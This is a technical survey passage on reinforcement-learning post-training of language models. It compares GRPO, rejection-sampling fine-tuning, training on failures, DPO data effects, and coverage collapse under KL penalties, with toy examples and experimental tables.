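Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the divergence and consider the target sound. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) agrees and adds an approximation of forward KL to GRPO. The method gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward, then trains the model's relative probabilities to match those shares. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct answer in the group gets an equal share, whatever its base probability. This changes both the target and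 the fitting criterion, so any improvement could come from either.

The main challenge comes from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which argues that reverse KL is mode-seeking only when the model is too restricted to match the target. For example, a bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks will settle on one peak under reverse KL and stretch across both under forward KL. A model that can set every probability freely will match both peaks with either form of KL.

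Some researchers argue that the target distribution itself often lacks variety. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the target distribution makes the better one about 10^43 times as likely. If two correct answers have equal rewards but one is 15 times rarer under the base model, it remains 15 times rarer in the target distribution, however well training works.

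GX-Chen and colleagues also distinguish fitting a target by forward KL from keeping the ordinary reward and replacing the penalty KL(q‖p) with KL(p‖q), as some developers do. With the replaced penalty, the optimum is proportional to p(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, and in the toy example C and D still stay at 2 to 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL penalty worked better than the forward one for mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. That result concerns the choice of penalty, so it is not evidence against α-DPG.

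To test their account, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. Their method, MARA, changes the reward. It finds the good output that the base model is most likely to produce, then raises the rewards of the other good outputs just enough to make all the good outputs equally likely in the target. In the toy example with β = 0.1, it would raise D's reward from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × log 2, or about 1.07. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. It also worked with the ordinary reverse-KL penalty, so reverse KL does not prevent a model from learning a varied target.

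However, the target cannot explain every collapsed run. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but some evidently settled on 2. A target that keeps the base model's ratio can never favour 2, so those runs must have gone wrong during training.

The target also cannot explain why GRPO solved fewer Lean problems. With right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted distribution is correct more often than the base model on any problem that the base model sometimes solves, so its pass@256 cannot be lower. With no KL penalty, as in the GRPO run, an optimal model would solve every such problem on the first attempt, so its pass@256 would not fall even if it produced only one proof for each. GRPO therefore lost problems because it failed to reach the optimum, whether through limits of the network, the path of training or poor generalisation to unseen problems. The published abstract of *KL-Regularized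 Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious than the first version. It describes the penalty as determining both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimises.

A different explanation concerns the path of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model with one adjustable number per output and no sampling noise. When it follows the gradient of the average reward, the probabilities of any two outputs i and j obey

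rate of change of log(q(i)/q(j)) = q(i) × a(i) − q(j) × a(j)

where a is an output's reward minus the current average. An output's own probability multiplies its update, so the more common of two equally good outputs pulls further ahead.

In the toy example, C and D both start with an advantage of 0.7, but C's update is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and D's is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Under the equation, the ratio of C to D rises from 2 in the base model to nearly 9 at 90% accuracy and about 40 at 99%. The model can represent the filtered target perfectly, and every split between C and D is equally good under the objective, so neither a restricted network nor a narrow target causes the concentration on C.

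Because a KL penalty changes the objective so that its optimum keeps both C and D, Sinha and colleagues are wrong to call the collapse unavoidable. To prevent it, they divide each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the sampled group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The correction also makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so this is another case where both the update and the target change.

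The strength of the penalty also matters. GRPO with β = 0.1 minimises a reverse KL, yet in the Lean experiment it reached 60.7% on pass@1 and 87.0% on pass@256, close to the 61.8% and 88.0% of α-DPG with α = 0. If reverse KL alone caused the loss of coverage, these two runs should have differed much more. The loss is most severe when the penalty is weak or absent, which fits Dymetman's analysis and the older result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) that maximising reward alone makes a language model's distribution collapse.

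*The Reasoning-creativity Trade-off* derives a decline in diversity for STaR, which imitates selected outputs, as well as for GRPO and DPO. The pattern of decline differs for each method.

The choice of divergence can change both which model is best within a restricted family and the path that training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these effects. They propose raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the path would be at least partly responsible. They left this test for future work, but their co-author Dymetman tried something similar in the three-token example. When the model could look at both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered target exactly, training from the base model at a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly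 reduced the collapse, so the path mattered in that case.

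## What can be learned from rejected outputs

The third premise of the argument for equivalence is that rejected outputs add nothing that the kept ones do not already supply. With unlimited samples, this is exactly true. If a verifier accepts a fraction α of the base model's outputs, the base distribution is a mixture:

p(y) = α × q⁺(y) + (1 − α) × q⁻(y)

Here q⁺ is the distribution of accepted outputs and q⁻ is that of rejected ones. A developer who knows p and α can calculate either distribution from the other. In practice, training uses only a few samples per prompt. If all of them are wrong, there are no accepted outputs to learn from for that prompt, but the model can still learn what to avoid from the rejected ones.

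### How rejected outputs enter the update

Suppose a verifier accepts C and D in the toy example, and four draws give A, B, A and C. RFT, REINFORCE and GRPO all move the model's parameters along the gradient of each draw's log-probability, multiplied by a weight. In the table, r is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Method | Weight | A | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
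| REINFORCE, rewards 0 and 1 | r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REINFORCE, rewards −1 and 1 | 2r − 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| GRPO | (r − group mean) / group standard deviation | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |

The methods in the first two rows make the same first update, after which REINFORCE draws new samples. Only the last two methods directly lower the probability of wrong outputs.

In a simple model with one adjustable score per output, rewarding C raises its score by 0.8 and lowers the scores of A, B and D by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, even though D is also correct. Penalising A lowers its score by 0.6 and raises those of B, C and D by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the largest increase goes to B, which is wrong. Rewarding a success therefore moves probability to an output known to be good, but takes some of it from other good outputs. A failure does not show which outputs should receive the probability taken from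 it.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for individual tokens. They conclude that rewarding successes narrows a model's output and penalising failures preserves its variety. But averaged over all possible draws from the toy model, rewarding only successes and penalising only failures change the four scores by exactly the same amounts (−0.12, −0.09, +0.14 and +0.07). This is because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from having few samples, reusing them, or other details of the algorithm.

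GRPO's weights also depend on the rest of the group. If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the group mean, so all the weights are zero. With eight answers per prompt, this happens 92% of the time if the model solves the prompt in 1% of attempts, 66% of the time if it solves it in 95% of attempts, and less than 1% of the time if it solves it in half. GRPO therefore learns mostly from prompts of intermediate difficulty.

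Among the prompts that remain, GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If one of a prompt's eight answers is correct, that answer has a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, each has a weight of 0.38, and the total is again 2.65. RFT with every correct answer kept would give the prompt with seven correct answers seven times as much influence as the prompt with one.

### A controlled comparison of GRPO and RFT

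GRPO's advantage might come entirely from this implicit choice of prompts. If so, RFT should match GRPO when trained on the prompts that GRPO would learn from. Chaudhry tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, training only a small set of added weights. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then compute a single number, such as the median of the remaining values.

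To measure difficulty, Chaudhry sampled eight answers per problem from the base model. Problems with at least six correct answers counted as easy, those with two to five as medium, and the rest as hard. There were three training sets:

- **Easy:** 100 easy problems.
- **Mixed:** 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems with between one and seven correct answers out of eight.

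Each method was run on each set with three random seeds. RFT had the advantage of settings chosen through a 27-run search, whereas GRPO used an untuned published recipe. Both methods used 19,200 sampled answers on the easy and mixed sets. On the curated set, RFT used 14,016 and GRPO used 19,200.

Before training, Chaudhry registered the hypotheses that mixed difficulty would help both methods, that curation would close much of the gap between RFT and GRPO, and that GRPO would still do better. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the standard deviation between seeds on 300 test problems and was in the same direction on 200 harder ones.

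The first results column below shows accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token. The second shows the average accuracy of randomly sampled answers. Pass@64 covers the first 100 test problems.

| Training | Test accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
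| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led RFT by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. GRPO's lead was similar whether or not it had more samples, so the extra samples on the curated set are unlikely to explain it. RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set, so the choice of prompts does not explain GRPO's advantage here. Training on the mixed set instead of the easy set improved RFT by 3.7 points, which met the criterion. GRPO's 4.4-point gain did not, because its results on the easy set varied widely between seeds.

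Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, and the RFT models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO reached 40.7%, 58.0% and 52.7% after training on the easy, mixed and curated sets, respectively. On easy problems, where the base model scored 92%, all the trained models scored between 92% and 97%.

GRPO made the model far more likely to succeed on a given attempt at problems it could sometimes solve before. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model already solved 98 of the 100, and no trained model solved more.

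Part of RFT's gain in sampled accuracy may come from format. In a control run, Chaudhry trained the model using GRPO with a reward for stating an explicit final answer, whether right or wrong. This raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, higher than any version of RFT, but lowered test accuracy to 63.7%. With random rewards, test accuracy fell to 47.7%, so GRPO improved test accuracy over the base model only when correct answers were rewarded.

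### Fresh samples or failures

RFT differed from GRPO mainly in that it learned only from successes and drew all its samples from the original model. Iterated RFT narrows the second difference by sampling from the latest model in each round (a later section covers the theory of repeated selection). Chaudhry ran three rounds on the curated set, keeping only correct answers each time. Test accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points that separated RFT from GRPO.

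The other 7.7 points cannot be credited to failures alone, because GRPO also drew new samples 300 times, while iterated RFT did so only twice after its initial draw from the base model. GRPO also used a higher learning rate, more samples and different weights for each prompt. The 3.2 points do not isolate the effect of fresh samples either, because iterated RFT trained on more examples and for more steps than single-round RFT. They are also close to the variation of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when evaluating the same model on a different machine.

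The length limit also complicates the comparison, because any answer that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong and GRPO's answers were longer. On the test problems, GRPO keeps a lead of at least six points even if every cut-off RFT answer counts as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. On the harder problems, where the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, the results are too uncertain to compare. In an exploratory check with twice the limit, GRPO led single-round RFT on the curated set by 15.0 points on the test problems and 11.5 on the harder ones.

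The experiment covers one kind of task and one small model. Its version of RFT could probably be better, since most of its examples came from easy problems. Testing a method that samples from the current model throughout training but learns only from successes would separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of learning from failures.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested such a method, called RAFT. In each iteration, RAFT takes 1,024 mathematics problems from a pool of about 860,000, samples four answers to each from the current model, and fine-tunes the model on the correct answers. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model since it produced the samples and limits the size of each update. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

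| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards −1 and 1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without using any failed outputs. This is consistent with Chaudhry's result, because RAFT++ resampled at every iteration and drew on thousands of times as many problems, whereas single-round RFT made four or eight passes over old answers to at most 100 problems. The experiments suggest that stale samples and a small set of prompts hurt RFT more than the lack of failed outputs did, although nobody has run both designs on the same task.

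RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown coincided with a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With less variety in its samples, the model had fewer new solutions to learn from. Training on failures seems to help by slowing this fall. Xiong and colleagues also kept entropy higher without failures, by letting each update raise a token's probability a little further, and RAFT++ improved in late training.

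Training on wrong answers did harm when every answer to a prompt was wrong. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of −1 and 1 penalises all of these answers without indicating what would be better. Removing such prompts gave the largest improvement of any change that Xiong and colleagues tried on the Llama model. Removing prompts whose answers were all correct did little by itself. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompt, and it matched GRPO while staying closer to the original model.

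Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts for which every sampled response is wrong. But in their experiments, subtracting each prompt's mean reward, which also gives those prompts zero weight, did not improve REINFORCE on its own. Ignoring them is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Training on failures alone

Surprisingly, failures from the current model are nearly enough to learn from, just as successes are. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers to each from the current model. One version learned only from correct answers, another only from wrong ones, and a third from both, with correct answers given a tenth of the weight.

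| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

A model trained only on incorrect answers ended up more accurate than one trained only on correct answers, and it kept all of the base model's coverage. Its entropy stayed close to the base model's, while the other model's dropped quickly. Since the two objectives have the same gradient on average, the gap must come from how the algorithm used its samples. Eight sampled answers cannot include every good solution, so rewarding the few that appear takes probability from the rest. The training also made several updates per batch, which repeated that error before new samples could correct it.

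Penalising failures can work only if the base model already gives good alternatives a reasonable probability, because much of the probability taken from failures goes to outputs that were already likely. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family. When they trained Qwen3-4B in a mode that hides some of its reasoning ability, training on failures alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to GRPO's 93.9%, while training on successes alone did not improve the model.

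### Why negative updates can destabilise training

Pushing down the probability of wrong answers is safe as long as the samples are fresh. A wrong answer that has become rare hardly ever turns up in a new batch, so the pressure on it stops. With a fixed batch the pressure continues. Le Roux and colleagues show that REINFORCE with rewards of −1 and 1 then maximises

Σ μ(y) × log q(y) over correct outputs − Σ μ(y) × log q(y) over wrong outputs

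where μ is the distribution that produced the samples. The first sum has a maximum, but the second part has no upper limit. In the toy example, output A contributes −0.4 × log q(A). This is 0.37 when q(A) is 0.4 and 3.7 when it is 0.0001, and it keeps growing as q(A) approaches zero. The model can always improve its score by making a wrong answer still rarer, even when that answer has practically disappeared, and the parameter changes needed to do so eventually damage everything else.

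Multiplying each update by the importance weight q(y)/μ(y) removes the problem in theory, because it recreates the effect of fresh samples. However, an output that has become much more likely gets a very large weight, and a good output that has become rare gets almost none. Le Roux and colleagues propose tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which treats the two kinds of output differently.

| Current probability divided by probability at sampling | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
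|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output, importance weight | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct output, TOPR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong output, fixed weight | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong output, importance weight | −0.1 | −1 | −3 |
| Wrong output, TOPR | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |

TOPR gives correct outputs the ordinary SFT update, so the model can recover a good answer that has become rare. The penalty on a wrong output fades as its probability approaches zero. For output A, the objective contains the term −q(A) whenever q(A) is at most 0.4. This term can't exceed zero, so lowering q(A) further once it is near zero barely improves the objective.

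Le Roux and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 16 answers per problem sampled in advance. REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs contained no recognisable final answer. PPO soon stopped learning because it ignores samples whose probability has already changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR, which did much better on problems that the model rarely or never solved.

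TOPR was most accurate when correct answers had about 10% to 20% of the total weight, and its accuracy fell markedly when they had more than half. A developer can adjust this share without collecting new data by subtracting a constant from the rewards. If half of the answers are correct, subtracting 0.8 turns rewards of 1 and −1 into 0.2 and −1.8, which gives correct answers a tenth of the weight.

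Choosing which answers to keep worked slightly better than sampling them uniformly. For each problem, Le Roux and colleagues generated 64 answers, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen incorrect ones. After repeated training, this scheme reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where the model had few correct answers to spare.

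Failures look more valuable in these results than in RAFT++'s, most likely because TOPR reuses old samples. As noted earlier, training only on successes tends to keep a model close to the one that generated the samples. This matters a great deal when samples are reused, but little when new ones arrive at every iteration.

### Failures in a supervised loss

The mixture formula at the start of this section suggests another way to use failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, rearrange it to express the distribution of wrong answers in terms of the model being trained. If q is meant to become the distribution of correct answers, then the wrong ones should follow

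q⁻(y) = (p(y) − α × q(y)) / (1 − α)

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) applies the SFT loss to both correct and wrong answers, making correct answers likely under q and wrong answers likely under q⁻. It needs no second network because q⁻ is defined by a formula containing q. In this formula, raising a wrong answer's probability under q⁻ lowers its probability under q.

In the toy example, α is 0.3 and q(A) starts at 0.4, so the formula gives 0.4 for output A and the loss is 0.92. If q(A) falls to zero, the formula gives 0.57, which is A's actual share of the wrong answers, and the loss is 0.56. The loss cannot fall any further, so unlike REINFORCE on a fixed batch, NFT does not reward the model for suppressing A without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, training on the wrong answers alone produces the distribution of correct answers.

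NFT and GRPO provably have identical gradients when the model has not changed since it produced the samples, provided that NFT weights each prompt by √((1 − α)/α). For a prompt with one correct answer in four, correct answers then get a weight of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58, as in the table of updates above. Once the model has changed, the gradients differ because GRPO drops a sample whose probability has changed too much in the direction of the update, whereas NFT adjusts the sample's weight gradually.

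The formula fails if a wrong answer becomes so likely that q⁻ would be negative, so NFT sets a minimum value. A very low minimum allows severe penalties for wrong answers that are gaining probability, which reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues chose a minimum that keeps the penalty from rising above its initial level.

The comparison used the same data and infrastructure for all the methods, and RFT also sampled from the current model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that samples extra prompts and drops those whose answers are all right or all wrong. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

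| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| RFT | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | not tested |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Comparing RFT with NFT gives the cleanest available measurement of what failures add, because the two methods differ in little else. Successes alone produced 83% of NFT's improvement on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. Failures added the remaining 3.4 and 6.4 points, which are too large to ignore. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more as models grow, but only the smaller model had specialised training in mathematics, so size may not be the cause. On AIME 2024, however, the smaller model scored higher with RFT (33.7%) than with NFT (32.0%).

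### Rejected responses in preference data

Every comparison between two outputs includes a rejected one, which both DPO and the preference-trained critics described in a later section use. For DPO, the quality of the rejected response matters much less than that of the chosen one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, took prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, collected five responses to each, and ranked the responses with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs. The scores below are for AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation on which the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

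| Quality of the response that varies | Best response chosen, rejected one varies | Worst response rejected, chosen one varies |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | – |

Changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same but used worse rejected ones, and the score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

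They also prove that one form of online DPO is almost the same as SFT. The chosen responses are fixed, and each rejected response is a fresh sample from the current model. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is

−β × (1 − P) × [gradient of log q(chosen) − gradient of log q(rejected)]

where P is the model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins. For small β, P stays close to 0.5. The gradient of log q, averaged over the model's own samples, is always zero, because the probabilities must continue to add up to 1. The rejected responses therefore cancel out to a first approximation, leaving the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. The next term is a weak KL penalty. Experiments agreed with the theorem. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and continued SFT on the chosen responses scored 35.8, while on another dataset the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

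The theorem has little bearing on verified failures, though. In its setting, a response counts as rejected simply because the current model produced it, even if it is excellent, so the label contains no information about quality. The chosen responses also came from people or other models, so the model could learn things from them that it could not learn from its own outputs. In GRPO, a verifier has separated the model's good answers from its bad ones, and the two groups do not cancel.

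Swamy and colleagues' online DPO is closer to GRPO in this respect, because it used a reward model to separate good samples from bad.

### Which failures are informative

Grading only the final answer does not show where the reasoning went wrong, and much of a failed response can be good. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 responses with wrong final answers, from a dataset of DeepSeek R1's long reasoning. The model improved greatly on competition problems and finished only 5% to 10% behind one trained on the same number of correct responses. The wrong responses often contained useful behaviour, such as checking a step and trying another approach. A method that penalises the whole response also discourages this behaviour, which may be why Xiong and colleagues found negative updates less reliable than positive ones.

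Plausible wrong answers appear to be more useful than obvious mistakes. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during a critical phase of training, an additional negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one, and that plausible wrong answers have an especially strong effect. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, so that the main model can learn from them.

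Rejections can also be more reliable than acceptances. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The available tests never rejected a correct program by Qwen3-4B, but 21% of the programs that passed were wrong. Training the model to imitate every program that passed would teach it those errors.

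NOPO learns only from the rejected programs. Its penalty fades as a program becomes less likely than it was under the original model, much as in TOPR. It also multiplies the penalty by the fraction of the group that passed, so groups in which every program failed have no effect. On CodeContests, NOPO's pass@512 was 67.0%, compared with 51.1% for the base model and 48.5% for GRPO. With a single attempt, GRPO scored highest at 37.2%, followed by NOPO at 26.9% and the base model at 25.0%. NOPO also depends on a verifier that catches enough mistakes. When the 8-billion-parameter version of the model judged its own answers to olympiad problems, it flagged only 9% of the wrong ones, and GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO even with 16 attempts per problem.

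## How direct optimisation can lose the best outputs during training

The fifth premise of the argument for equivalence is that direct optimisation reaches its own target. A policy gradient learns only from outputs that the current model still produces, so it can stall if the best ones become rare on the way. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues measure this risk with response coverage, the average over prompts of

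1 / (the model's probability of an optimal response)

Lower is better, as with the similar measure of coverage described earlier. The base model in the toy example has a value of 10. Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model solves one prompt half the time and another once in 1,000 attempts, its coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501.

### How many draws best-of-n needs

If a model gives an optimal response to a prompt with probability p, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most exp(−np), which is less than 1/(np). The average of 1/p over prompts is the response coverage, so best-of-n fails with probability at most coverage/n. Drawing coverage/ε outputs per prompt therefore finds an optimal one with probability at least 1 − ε.

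For the toy prompt and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 200 draws, although 29 are enough. It overestimates here because it also has to hold when prompts differ widely in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 99% of prompts on every attempt and each of the others once in 901 attempts on average. Its coverage is also 10, but it needs 625 draws per prompt to cut the overall failure rate to 0.5%, compared with 51 for the toy prompt.

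Coverage may get worse during policy gradient training because the samples come from the model being trained. Best-of-n avoids this by always sampling from the base model, which doesn't change.

### How a good output crowds out the best one

Suppose a base model produces an excellent output with probability 0.1 and a good one with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.5 is spread over a huge number of bad outputs. The rewards are 1 for excellent, 0.99 for good and 0 for bad. The model has one adjustable score per output, and each probability is proportional to exp(score).

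With a learning rate of 1, the exact policy gradient changes each output's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.496 at first. The excellent output's score rises by 0.1 × 0.504 = 0.050, and the good output's score by 0.4 × 0.494 = 0.198. Each bad output is so rare that its score hardly changes. Because the good output's score rises so quickly, it takes probability from all the others, including the excellent one. The table shows this process in small steps.

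| Bad outputs | Good output | Excellent output | Average reward | Response coverage | Gradient for the excellent output's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.496 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.874 | 0.026 | 0.891 | 38 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.0027 | 0.980 | 370 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.9987 | 0.0003 | 0.989 | 3,700 | 0.000003 |

The average reward rises throughout, while the excellent output becomes several hundred times rarer. Once the bad outputs are nearly gone, the model can improve only by moving probability from the good output to the excellent one. This raises the reward only slightly, and the gradient multiplies that small gain by the excellent output's tiny probability, so training can still recover in principle, but only very slowly. Sinha and colleagues' equation describes the same self-reinforcing effect between equally good outputs, but here the effect favours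 the good output over the excellent one.

### A lower bound on training time

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can make training exponentially slow. Their example has one prompt. The best response has a reward of 1, the runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε, and at least 1/ε other responses have a reward of 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6, the runner-up 1/3 and the others 1/2 in total. The base model's response coverage is 6, and 17 draws from it have a 95% chance of including the best response.

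The theorem applies to REINFORCE with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling plays no part. It covers any KL penalty towards the base model, including none, and any learning rate α up to 1/5. If the average reward eventually stays within ε of the maximum, then the model's coverage must first have deteriorated to at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / 7

and training must have taken at least exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 × α × √ε) steps. The average reward rises at every step of the collapse. With α = 1/5, the bounds are as follows.

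| ε | Runner-up's reward | Worst coverage, at least | Steps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 388 | 681 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10 billion | 57 billion |

The first row is uninformative because coverage was already 6 at the start. The bound becomes severe only when the developer demands very high accuracy and the runner-up is almost as good as the best response. In that case, a model stuck on the runner-up loses very little average reward. Without a KL penalty, the bound is much stronger and exceeds 10²⁵ steps at ε = 0.001.

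A larger gap in reward can also cause a long delay. In a numerical demonstration with 102 responses, the runner-up had a reward of 0.8 and the best response had a base probability of 1/16. REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

The KL penalty does not prevent the collapse because it has to be weak. To come within ε of the maximum reward in the theorem's example, a model must give the best response a probability of at least 2/3, which makes it at least twice as likely as the runner-up. Under the base model, the best response is only half as likely as the runner-up, so tilting must multiply the ratio of their probabilities by at least 4. Tilting multiplies this ratio by exp(3ε/β), so β can be at most about 2.2ε.

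Such a weak penalty does little to protect a rare output. In the three-way example with β = 0.005, the target gives more probability to the excellent output than to the good one. But once the excellent output's probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.0027, the penalty adds only 0.018 to its effective reward, and the gradient still multiplies the result by that small probability.

### Resetting the reference

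The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to penalise distance from a recent copy of the model instead of the base model.

1. Set the reference to the current model.
2. Train towards the tilted distribution of that reference, using a strong KL penalty.
3. Repeat.

If every round reached its target exactly, t rounds would multiply the base distribution by exp(t × reward/β). A single tilt with β/t would give the same final distribution by a different path. With β = 1 in the toy example, the probability of D rises from 0.10 to 0.43, 0.75 and then 0.90 over three rounds. In the three-way example, the probability of the excellent output rises from 0.10 to 0.15 after one round and 0.21 after five, instead of collapsing. The excellent output still takes about 139 rounds to become as likely as the good output, because their rewards differ by only 0.01.

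A strong penalty helps because it keeps each target close to the model training starts from. Outputs in the target then can't become very rare during the round, so their gradients stay large enough to be useful. In the 102-response demonstration, the penalty with resets was about 30 times as strong as the fixed one. Training reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with a reset every 10.

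Real training does not solve each round exactly, and errors accumulate. Over T rounds, the proof requires the KL divergence from each new model to its target to be at most

1 / (64 × coverage × T² × log(eT))

For 100 rounds and a coverage of 10, this is about 0.00000003. If training meets the requirement, then on at least 79% of prompts, every model produced during training gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, so ordinary training is unlikely to meet the requirement.

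### Which methods have a guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and gradient steps needed can be polynomial in the base model's coverage and 1/ε, instead of exponential. Their proofs cover simplified versions of several methods, all with resets.

- **PPO without clipping** reuses each batch for several updates and corrects for changes in the model with importance weights. Its bound on gradient steps is proportional to coverage/ε³, up to logarithmic factors.
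- **PPO with clipping** limits the influence of large importance weights. The general proof bounds the number of samples but assumes that each round's optimisation succeeds. Whether clipping without a KL penalty can preserve coverage is an open question.
- **Kimi-type methods**, named after a family of Chinese language models, train β × log(q/reference) to match each response's reward minus the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting the average slightly shifts the target, so this method needs a stronger penalty and more rounds. Its bound grows as 1/ε^3.5.
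- **On-policy Rebel** fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. The shift in the target cancels.

The online form of DPO also compares pairs of fresh samples, but it keeps the base model as its reference. In a version that fits reward differences with a squared loss, the loss gradient at the model that produced the samples is −4β times the policy gradient with a KL penalty. If the developer draws new samples after every step, gradient descent on this loss follows the same path as REINFORCE, apart from the step size, so new samples alone do not prevent the collapse.

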